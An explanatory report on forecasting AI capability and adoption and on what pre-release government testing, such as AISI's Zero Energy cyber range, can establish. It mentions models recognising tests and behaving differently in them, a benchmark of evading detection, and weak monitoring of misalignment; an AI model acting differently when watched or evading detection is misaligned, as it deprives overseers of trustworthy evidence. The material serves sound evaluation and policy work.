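Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate four stages: invention of new AI methods, product development, adoption by individuals, and diffusion, in which organisations and laws change to make full use of the products. Invention can be very fast without speeding up diffusion, because each stage has its own limits.

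One limit is safety. Where mistakes can do serious harm, an organisation needs evidence that a system works in its own setting, and good test results may not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Another limit is that organisations must rearrange their work. Electric power took about 40 years to raise factory productivity noticeably because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against reading too much into the number of people who have tried AI. In a 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

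OpenClaw suggests that not every stage of adoption has to be slow. A person could install it on a private laptop in an evening, without going through a purchasing department. Some people evidently brought it to work before their employers had a policy. CyberDesserts reports that in March the Chinese government restricted OpenClaw at state enterprises and agencies, and that bank employees had to declare copies they had already installed.

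Quick adoption didn't always last. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that 75.4% of the agents it had first classed as autonomous later disappeared from the site. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that individuals installing a free program counts as adoption, which they accept can be fast, and that their prediction is about diffusion. That reply is fair, but their argument then gives an official less reassurance about crime, because a criminal needs no regulator's approval and can put up with an agent that fails nine times in ten.

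The evidence from companies fits their argument better. In February, Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that security experts expected businesses to follow hobbyists slowly. In IBM's *OpenClaw, Moltbook and the future of AI agents*, one of the company's engineers also thought workplace use was unlikely soon. Mozilla's 2026 survey of about 1,400 developers found that projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those with closed ones. When asked about obstacles to using open models, 27% named computing costs, 26% security, privacy or legal compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Better models alone would leave most of these obstacles in place.

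Suppliers can remove some obstacles to adoption faster than the history of electricity would suggest. Within six months of OpenClaw becoming popular, Microsoft had announced a version with the identity and security controls that companies expect. A company that already buys Microsoft's software may be able to switch on such an agent without choosing a new supplier or building its own system. But announcements aren't evidence of use, and a company that switches on an agent must still decide which decisions to trust it with. A forecaster should therefore expect individuals to take up a useful agent within weeks or months and ordinary firms to take years to reorganise around it, with hospitals and other safety-critical organisations slower still.

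### Building low, middle and high cases

The forecaster first chooses one unit, such as people who use an agent for work at least once a week, and converts every available figure into it. The forecaster then sets a low, middle and high value for each quantity the answer depends on. Suppose an official in April 2026 had wanted to forecast how many people would use OpenClaw for work at least once a week in April 2027.

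| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using it in April 2026 | 60,000 | 420,000 | 3 million |
| Change over the year | Halves | Doubles | Grows eightfold |
| Share who use it weekly for work | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The low figure for current users is the number of installations in the March Censys count, assuming one person per installation, and the high figure is the unsourced claim of 3 million. The middle figure is their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which suits quantities that may be wrong by a large factor. The values in the other two rows are illustrative assumptions. A decline like Moltbook's would justify the low value for growth, and a survey could replace the guesses in the last row.

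Multiplying the middle values gives 168,000 people. Multiplying the low values gives 3,000 and multiplying the high values gives about 9.6 million, but those results are too extreme. If each low value has a one-in-ten chance of being too high, and the three are independent, the chance that all three are too high is one in a thousand.

A better method combines the errors as factors. The low and high values differ from the middle by a factor of about 7 for current users, 4 for growth and 2 for the share at work. If the errors are independent, the combined factor is

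F = exp(√((ln 7)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 2)²)) ≈ 12

The low case is then 168,000 divided by 12, or about 14,000 people, and the high case is 168,000 multiplied by 12, or about 2 million. The range should be wider if the errors tend to fall in the same direction, for example because a program that keeps growing also becomes more useful at work.

The largest source of uncertainty in the calculation is the number of current users. If the official could learn this number to within a factor of 1.5, perhaps by asking the companies that sell tokens to OpenClaw's users, the combined uncertainty would fall from a factor of 12 to about 5. An economic forecast needs that improvement to be of much use. A misuse forecast would gain little from it, since even the low estimate has thousands of regular users. For that forecast, the official would do better to find out what the most capable users can already do.

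## Checking past forecasts and writing a new one

After estimating the frontier, the access lag and uptake, a forecaster has to decide how much to trust the result. The most useful evidence is how similar earlier forecasts turned out. Several groups have published forecasts precise enough to score, and their errors vary widely by subject.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter about AI, invited its readers to make forecasts about AI in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of them had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.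 One might expect people with these views to overestimate progress.

The table compares their median forecasts with the results. OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering, and the starting figures in brackets include its scores. OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
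|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

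A forecast is useful only if it beats the assumption that nothing will change. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low, but assuming no change would have given an error of 47 points. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was off by less than one point, while assuming that o3's score would stand would have given an error of almost 17. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was only slightly better than assuming no change, with an error of seven points instead of nine.

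Forecast errors in points can also be expressed in months. If Cybench scores had risen evenly through 2025, they would have passed the forecast of 62% in late July, five months early. OSWorld scores would have passed their forecast about three months early. Epoch AI suspects two mistakes in the Cybench forecasts, based on the reasons some respondents gave. Some called the benchmark hard without extending its past trend, and others thought laboratories would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

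The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to that figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion, so the old data account for roughly half the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents expected revenue to keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew 4.8-fold.

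The median forecast of public concern was more than three times too high, and repeating the previous year's figure would have been much more accurate. Some forecasters who gave the highest figures had expected job losses and safety worries to bring AI to the public's attention.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would go from low to medium, 65% that model autonomy would too, and 30% that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high. All three happened. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

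Forecasters often score probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The median answers to the three questions score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than always answering 50%, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

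For each numerical question, between a third and two-fifths of those who answered also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The average across all seven questions was 77%, which looks well calibrated even though the revenue ranges were not. A forecaster should therefore check the width of past ranges separately for each subject.

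### A statistical forecast of the same benchmarks

Pimpale and colleagues published their benchmark forecasts for January 2026 at about the same time, so a fitted curve can be compared with the judgement of several hundred people.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | AI Digest median | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, strong elicitation | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, strong elicitation | 66% | 62% | 82% |
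| RE-Bench, limited elicitation | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The two methods made nearly the same errors on the first two benchmarks. The curve's error on SWE-bench Verified was six points, below the backtest's typical error of 9.5 points, but its error on Cybench was 16 points. Scoring the simple-scaffold forecasts would require running the later models in the same scaffold.

On RE-Bench, the survey did far better than the curve. The comparison is a little unfair to the curve, because its RE-Bench data came from runs with little elicitation and the winning result, by Gemini 3 Pro, covered only five of the seven tasks. But the survey's respondents could also take account of the new reasoning models, which some argued were well suited to tasks of this kind, while nearly all the curve's data came from older models.

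Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that a model would match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model did so about a year earlier. They expected a model to score 90% on Cybench around December 2026 too, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Epoch AI describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners received on 7 April 2026, as having essentially saturated Cybench. Both events fell close to the early end of the intervals. The RE-Bench interval was nearly eight years wide, so an official could hardly have used it to schedule a policy.

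### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May, panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The longest it had measured at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

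On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The frontier had already grown almost as much as the experts expected for the whole year, with more than seven months left.

The experts' median implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025. Faisal cites a doubling time of 3.6 months for the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon kept doubling at that rate after 8 May, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of December, four times the experts' median. METR has since changed its tasks, so this only roughly indicates how large the error may be.

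The panel's answers were also hard to reconcile. The median expert gave an even chance that models would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2030. That would mean the horizon doubled only about once in roughly three years, from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Medians from separate questions needn't fit together perfectly, but a forecaster whose answers imply such a sharp slowdown should look for a reason. The superforecasters' median for eight hours was 2028.

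Another forecast failed even faster. One team measures models' time horizon, meaning how long a task they can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the team predicted a horizon of seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is imprecise because the model has almost saturated the team's tasks, but even its lower limit of eight minutes exceeds the prediction for 2028.

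Cotra had come third in the AI Digest survey, but she still had to raise her year-end forecast within two months. Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

The next AI Digest survey closed on 25 January 2026, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027* and helped design the survey. The survey covers benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion, and nobody can score it fully until 2026 ends.

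### Which errors recur

People have underestimated language models for several years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, which covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI. Both underestimated progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the actual results on three language benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, while superforecasters had assigned 9%, 7% and 20%.

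By 2025, forecasts for general benchmarks had become fairly accurate, at least among AI Digest's readers. Forecasts for hacking were less accurate, and their error grew in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: three to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

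Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw, so they give little evidence of whether it can find new ones. The 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in computing credits for the search, and older models with that budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, learned of only one minor flaw from Mythos Preview, along with four false alarms. The evidence that forecasters underestimated progress is therefore much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

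The evidence in biology is harder to interpret. Respondents to the AI Digest survey mostly doubted that a model could give someone with basic training meaningful help towards a biological or chemical weapon. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met this standard, and mentions another study in which superforecasters and biologists drastically underestimated how much AI would help. But the survey question depended on how OpenAI classified its own models. The largest laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, found no clear effect on whether novices completed the central tasks. A developer treated the risk as high sooner than forecasters expected, but it is still unclear how much they underestimated what novices can achieve with AI.

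Even accurate benchmark forecasts can mislead someone who wants to know what users will get done. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on their employees' use of AI. At 80% reliability, Naam puts the frontier on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from Google's (about 9 minutes).

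The 26.7-hour figure is a conversion from a capability index. It is about four times as long as the horizon would be if it had doubled every 3.6 months since METR's measurement in May, but the gap would still be around thirtyfold with the lower number. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses, and employees may save their hardest problems for AI. The size of the gap is therefore very uncertain, but an official shouldn't describe a benchmark horizon of 40 hours as a week's work that any user can hand over.

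These records suggest a different adjustment for each kind of forecast. The median forecast for a general benchmark with a clear trend needs no correction. For hacking, the forecaster should raise the upper end of the range enough to allow for another jump of several months. A revenue forecast should start from the latest figure and allow for growth well above the recent rate, and a forecast of public attitudes should start from no change. Nearly all the evidence comes from two years of unusually fast progress, so these adjustments could be wrong if progress slows.

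### Combining the frontier trend with the access lag

Open-weight models that trail the frontier by L months will reach, in a year, the level that the frontier reaches in 12 − L months. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every d months, the open-weight horizon in a year is

H = H₀ × 2^((12 − L)/d)

where H₀ is today's frontier horizon. The table applies this to three pairs of values within the range of the published estimates, with H₀ at 40 hours.

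| Case | Lag L | Doubling time d | Multiple of today's frontier | Open-weight horizon in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 7 months | 7 months | 1.6 | about 66 hours |
| Middle | 4 months | 4 months | 4 | 160 hours |
| Fast | 3 months | 3.5 months | 5.9 | about 240 hours |

The lag and the doubling time matter about equally here. Lengthening the lag in the middle case from four months to seven reduces the multiple from 4 to 2.4, and lengthening the doubling time by the same three months reduces it to 2.2. For hacking, the lag of four to seven months and Lyptus Research's doubling time of 5.7 months give a multiple between 1.8 and 2.6.

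With a lag of four months, only frontier progress over the next eight months affects the result. Laboratories have probably begun work on many of the models involved. A sudden acceleration in the autumn would change what closed models can do in December, but the public would get those capabilities later.

The same formula works for other groups of users if the forecaster changes the lag, L. People who pay for the best public model have no lag when H₀ counts only released models, so with a four-month doubling time their horizon would grow eightfold in a year, minus whatever safeguards block. People who run models at home have a much longer lag. If it is 12 months, they will have today's frontier horizon in a year. Using solresol's estimates, their horizon in a year would be about 28 hours with a 14-month lag or 2.5 hours with a 28-month lag.

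If a tester has directly measured the horizon of today's best open-weight model, the forecaster can multiply that figure by 2^(12/d) and leave out L. This is safer because it removes one uncertain number, but the forecaster still has to assume that the lag stays constant.

That assumption could easily fail. If the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their parameters tomorrow, the open-weight horizon in the middle case would stay at its present 20 hours, except for gains from better scaffolds. If a closed laboratory published the parameters of a frontier model, the lag would briefly fall to zero. Another seven-month jump at the frontier would multiply the middle result by 3.4, but only if it came within the next eight months and open-weight developers matched it in the usual time.

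The formula also applies a lag measured on one kind of task to other kinds, although open-weight models have trailed further behind on long hacking operations than on short ones. It also gives a smooth curve, but users get new abilities in steps. If the next strong open-weight model comes out a week after the forecast's end date, the forecast will look too high even though the trend was right.

To turn the three cases into a range, the forecaster also has to include the error in today's horizon, and can use ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for it. The slow case is below the middle one by a factor of 2.4, and the fast case is above it by a factor of 1.5. If these errors are independent, combining them as in the OpenClaw example gives a range of about 50 to 400 hours, with a middle figure of 160. Treating this as an 80% range is a judgement, because nobody has scored enough forecasts of this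 kind to calculate one.

### Writing a forecast that others can check

Many of the questions in these surveys had problems with their wording. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores at the beginning and end of the year came from different versions of the test. The FrontierMath starting score of about 24% came from OpenAI, while the final score came from Epoch AI, whose own test had given o3 only 18.7%. Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest possible score. A forecaster can avoid these problems by specifying the version of the test, who runs it and the maximum score.

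A forecast also needs to specify the version of the model. Two versions of Mythos Preview were in circulation, and Epoch AI found that the earlier one was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the one released to partners was much better. People who argued about whether "Mythos Preview" had beaten GPT-5.5 were sometimes discussing different versions.

A question can also measure something other than the event of interest. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of one question in *Introducing LEAP* after the blogger titotal pointed out an error. The question had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later say that an event had happened. Someone who gives the event a 30% chance may reasonably give a different answer to that question.

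METR's measurements are the obvious way to settle a forecast about time horizons, but METR warns that it may test a model late or skip it, so the forecast needs a second source. The forecast also needs a fixed method, because METR found that its trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by between 28% and 47%.

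The example record below is based on the middle case. The 75% in the third row comes from a smooth distribution fitted to the median and the lower end of the range.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of forecast | 15 December 2026 |
| Statement | On 15 December 2027, the longest 50% time horizon of any open-weight model will be between 50 and 400 hours (80% range), with a median of 160 |
| Threshold | There is a 75% chance that it will exceed 80 hours |
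| Model | Anyone can download its parameters by the end date |
| Test | Software tasks from METR's November 2026 suite, with a public scaffold and METR's usual token budget |
| Who settles it | METR, or a contractor named in advance if METR has not tested the leading open-weight model by 15 March 2028 |
| If the suite is too easy | Score only the threshold |
| Review date | 15 August 2027 |

With the threshold, the unit can score the forecast even if the test can't distinguish 160 hours from 300. The formula puts the review in mid-August because, with a lag of four months, the closed models that the open-weight ones will have to match should be out by then. The unit can then replace the projected frontier with the measured one, leaving only the lag uncertain.

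The unit would learn little from checking the open-weight horizon earlier. By mid-June, the horizon should be about 36 hours in the slow case, 57 in the middle case and 72 in the fast case, and the measurement error is as large as the differences between these figures. Growth since December, measured on the same tasks, is a better guide.

The unit should also ask several people for their estimates before settling on a range. AI systems can now provide a second opinion. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. A team of all 274 programs trailed by 12 points, so the unit should choose programs with good records instead of averaging them all. These results cover general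 forecasting questions, and the programs may do worse on questions about AI.

### Signs that should prompt an early revision

The unit should revise the forecast before August if a new closed model's horizon on the same suite is more than twice or less than half the projected value, or if the average lag leaves the range of three to seven months. It should also revise the forecast if a major open-weight developer stops publishing parameters or a new public scaffold greatly improves existing models. If METR changes its tasks, the unit should restate the starting value on the new suite before deciding whether the growth rate has changed.

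The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is a useful model of how to record a revision because later readers can check each input separately. It gives several reasons for changing the doubling time, including METR's revised trend and the horizons of newly released models. It also reports that one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had estimated that AI needs a three-year time horizon to automate coding, but cut this to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6.

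The unit should keep the original forecast and score it along with every revision. Otherwise, a forecaster who corrects a bad estimate in November will appear to have been right all year, even though officials may have used the first estimate to set a testing budget in January.

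## Deciding what central testing can establish

Once a unit has a forecast, it has to decide which abilities to test for and how much to rely on the results. Governments mostly rely on central tests run shortly before a model's release. Such a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much harder to show that nobody will get that ability out of the model later.

### How a pre-release evaluation works

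The developer and the testing body first agree on which version of the model the testers will get, how long they will have it, which safeguards will be switched off, and what they may publish. The testers choose tasks and define success, connect the model to a scaffold and tools, and set a budget for each attempt. They run every task several times, then read the records of the runs to check that the model didn't cheat and that the equipment worked. The developer usually sees the findings before the public does, and the published version may leave some of them out.

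Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range that AISI has built, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had left a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but it left none in Zero Energy because it wanted to know whether a model could discover a way in by itself.

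AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the range between 10 and 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model the following week, and AISI published its results on 1 December. The model broke into the network in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

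The test's conditions limit what it can establish. AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. No security team watched the network or responded to the attack, and the network was smaller than most companies', with no cloud systems or real users. The testers also mistakenly gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, so although the models had no passwords, they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The result shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a well-defended network from a foothold when nobody is watching. It doesn't show whether the model could get in from outside or escape a security team's notice. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to start some attempts from outside the network and others from a foothold.

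### What a central body does well

Few organisations could have built Zero Energy, which needed months of specialist work and advice from a national security agency. A government body can also build tests from knowledge it can't share. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for hacking, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Secrecy keeps attackers from learning from the test and developers from training on the answers, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the test is good.

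A central body can also give competing developers' models the same test. A week after the OpenAI results, AISI published those for Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Model | Developer | Successes on Zero Energy | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None | No success |
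| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 0 of 12 | No success |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 0 of 12 | No success |

No developer could easily have produced this table, because companies don't normally give their rivals unrestricted versions of their models. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, so OpenAI's models went from no successes to complete success in about four months. Comparisons between developers are less certain, since they depend on whether every model had the same budget and the same accidental head start.

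### Why a failure proves less than a success

A successful test can establish that a model can do a task under the tested conditions, but a failed test can't establish that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have used the wrong scaffold, too small a budget or too few attempts. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI described even the successful results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9.

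The number of attempts matters more than it may seem. Suppose a model would break into a network 5% of the time. The chance that it fails 12 runs in a row is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the testers would probably record no successes at all. An attacker who could afford 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one. If a model fails all of n independent runs, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

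p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 failures, p is 22%. To bring it below 1%, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row, which at $168 a run would cost about $50,000 for one model with one scaffold on one range. Bringing p below 0.1% would cost about $500,000. The result would still not show what an attacker with a better scaffold could do.

Two evaluators reached different conclusions about the limits of GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI found that the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. The two may have meant different things by "hardened", and the model had a head start in AISI's test. Even so, an official who took Irregular's finding as the limit of the model's ability would probably have underestimated the model.

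Developers have begun to act on such doubts. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe similar decisions about biological and chemical weapons in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models, although none could establish whether its model was dangerous.

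The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that a model's performance in pre-release tests doesn't reliably predict how useful or harmful it will be in the real world. Tests can overestimate a model's abilities, since a model that breaks into an unmonitored test network may fail against a real company with security staff. They can also underestimate them, because even a model that failed every test may succeed after users write a better scaffold.

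### What holds the testers back

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some evaluators now get only days with a model before its release, instead of weeks. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took four days. Running one attempt at a time, a team would have finished about six runs of median length in that time, or two with the slower GPT-6 Astra. AISI had to run several at once to complete 12.

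Evaluators can't always do that. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer caps its traffic. Suppose the cap leaves each tester 200,000 tokens a minute. One attempt with 200 million tokens, the budget AISI gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, would take almost 17 hours, and 12 attempts would take more than eight days. A tester with four days would have to cut the budget or the number of attempts, and either would make a failure less informative.

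Testers can't insist on better terms because the companies provide access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to "stay on their good side". He attributed the short windows, limited connections and costly benchmarks to this dependence. An evaluator who publishes an unwelcome finding may fear getting less time with the next model. Outsiders can't easily tell how often that fear changes a report.

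Good tests are also becoming more expensive. Someone asked the evaluation company EquiStamp to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid for the same information. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose much of its value as a test once the software's maker fixed it. Timing two human experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would also require 3,200 hours of work, which would cost $480,000 at $150 an hour.

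A test can become saturated before it has been useful enough to justify the work put into it. AISI spent five months on the Zero Energy range, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it to last much longer. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra reached 100% in two of three categories of short hacking challenges, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%. Only the third category, which tests whether a model can evade detection, left room for improvement, with scores of 52% and 51%.

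Testers can still learn something from a saturated test by recording time and cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both always succeeded on Zero Energy, but the newer model needed about 36% as much time and cost 39% as much. But testers can't use a saturated test to put an upper limit on a model's ability. Anthropic had used a set of tests to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, the company had to ask 16 of its own researchers whether the model could do that job. They answered no, but outsiders may reasonably give less weight to a company's survey of its staff than to a test.

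Forecasts can help testers choose the difficulty of a new test. Suppose a range takes five months to build and should stay useful for a year after that. Its designers have to aim at what models will be able to do in 17 months. If the time horizon for hacking doubles every 5.7 months, as Lyptus Research estimated, the hardest tasks should be about eight times as long as those today's best models can manage. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they should be about 26 times as long. Designers who can't afford to build tasks that long could add defences in stages, so that the range remains difficult after a model has beaten the first stage.

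Models have also become better at recognising tests and may behave differently in them, so good behaviour during an evaluation is weaker evidence than it used to be.

Even a thorough evaluation may be of limited use to people who can read only the public version. METR's October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's redactions create a similar problem for readers of METR's November assessment of AI research. Companies may have good reasons for withholding details that would help attackers or competitors, but an official with the right to read the full version should do so before relying on the public one.

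### More combinations than anyone can test

A testing body that wanted to know what all users could do would have to test every common combination of model, scaffold, tools and budget. For a sense of scale, the consultancy Booz Allen (2026) tested 18 models as autonomous attackers on one company network. Suppose a government wanted to test 18 models with ten scaffolds, five sets of tools and permissions, and three budgets. The number of combinations would be

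18 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 2,700

Ten attempts at each make 27,000 runs. If every run took as long and cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the programme would cost about $4.5 million and take 173 days with 100 runs going at all times. The programme would cover only one range in one field, and several of the models would be out of date by the end.

Updates make this worse. Suppose developers replace each model twice a year and update each scaffold monthly. Each new model version adds 150 combinations, and each new scaffold version adds 270. Over a year, model updates would add 5,400 combinations and scaffold updates 32,400, or about 100 a day in total. Scaffolds would account for six-sevenths of the work, even though central bodies usually plan their tests around model releases.

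The numbers in this example are assumptions, and many combinations would give nearly the same result. Testers who want to know whether an ability exists can run far fewer tests by starting with the strongest model, the best scaffold and the largest budget. This works only if they can identify the best scaffold before users do, and few people would have picked OpenClaw in December 2025. If testers choose combinations at random and 1% are dangerous, they need to test about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a dangerous one.

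### Choosing what triggers a test

A testing body can't test everything, so it needs a rule for when to test. Legislators have often based this rule on the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can report this figure before the model is finished, and small developers with small models don't have to do anything.

The rule works less well when developers learn to train capable models with less computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier models, applies only above 10²⁶, so a tester who used the same threshold would miss those models. A lower threshold would help for a while, but Ho and colleagues estimated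 that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The threshold would have to fall at the same rate to cover the same capability, and it still wouldn't account for improvements in scaffolds.

OpenAI's leaders have suggested a different measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text:

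perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token before seeing it. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4. At 50% it is 2, and at 100% it is 1. A tester can calculate perplexity quickly on any new text, without building a cyber range or paying experts to write questions.

Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. It is also easy to game. A limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, presumably because practising tasks can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. A further problem for forecasts about ordinary users is that a new scaffold can let people do much more with a model without changing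 its perplexity.

Measured capability is closest to what an official cares about. According to Pillsbury, the June executive order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) use the classified benchmark to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". OpenAI also sets its levels by capability. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. AISI concluded that the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's decision to rate its Astra models Critical.

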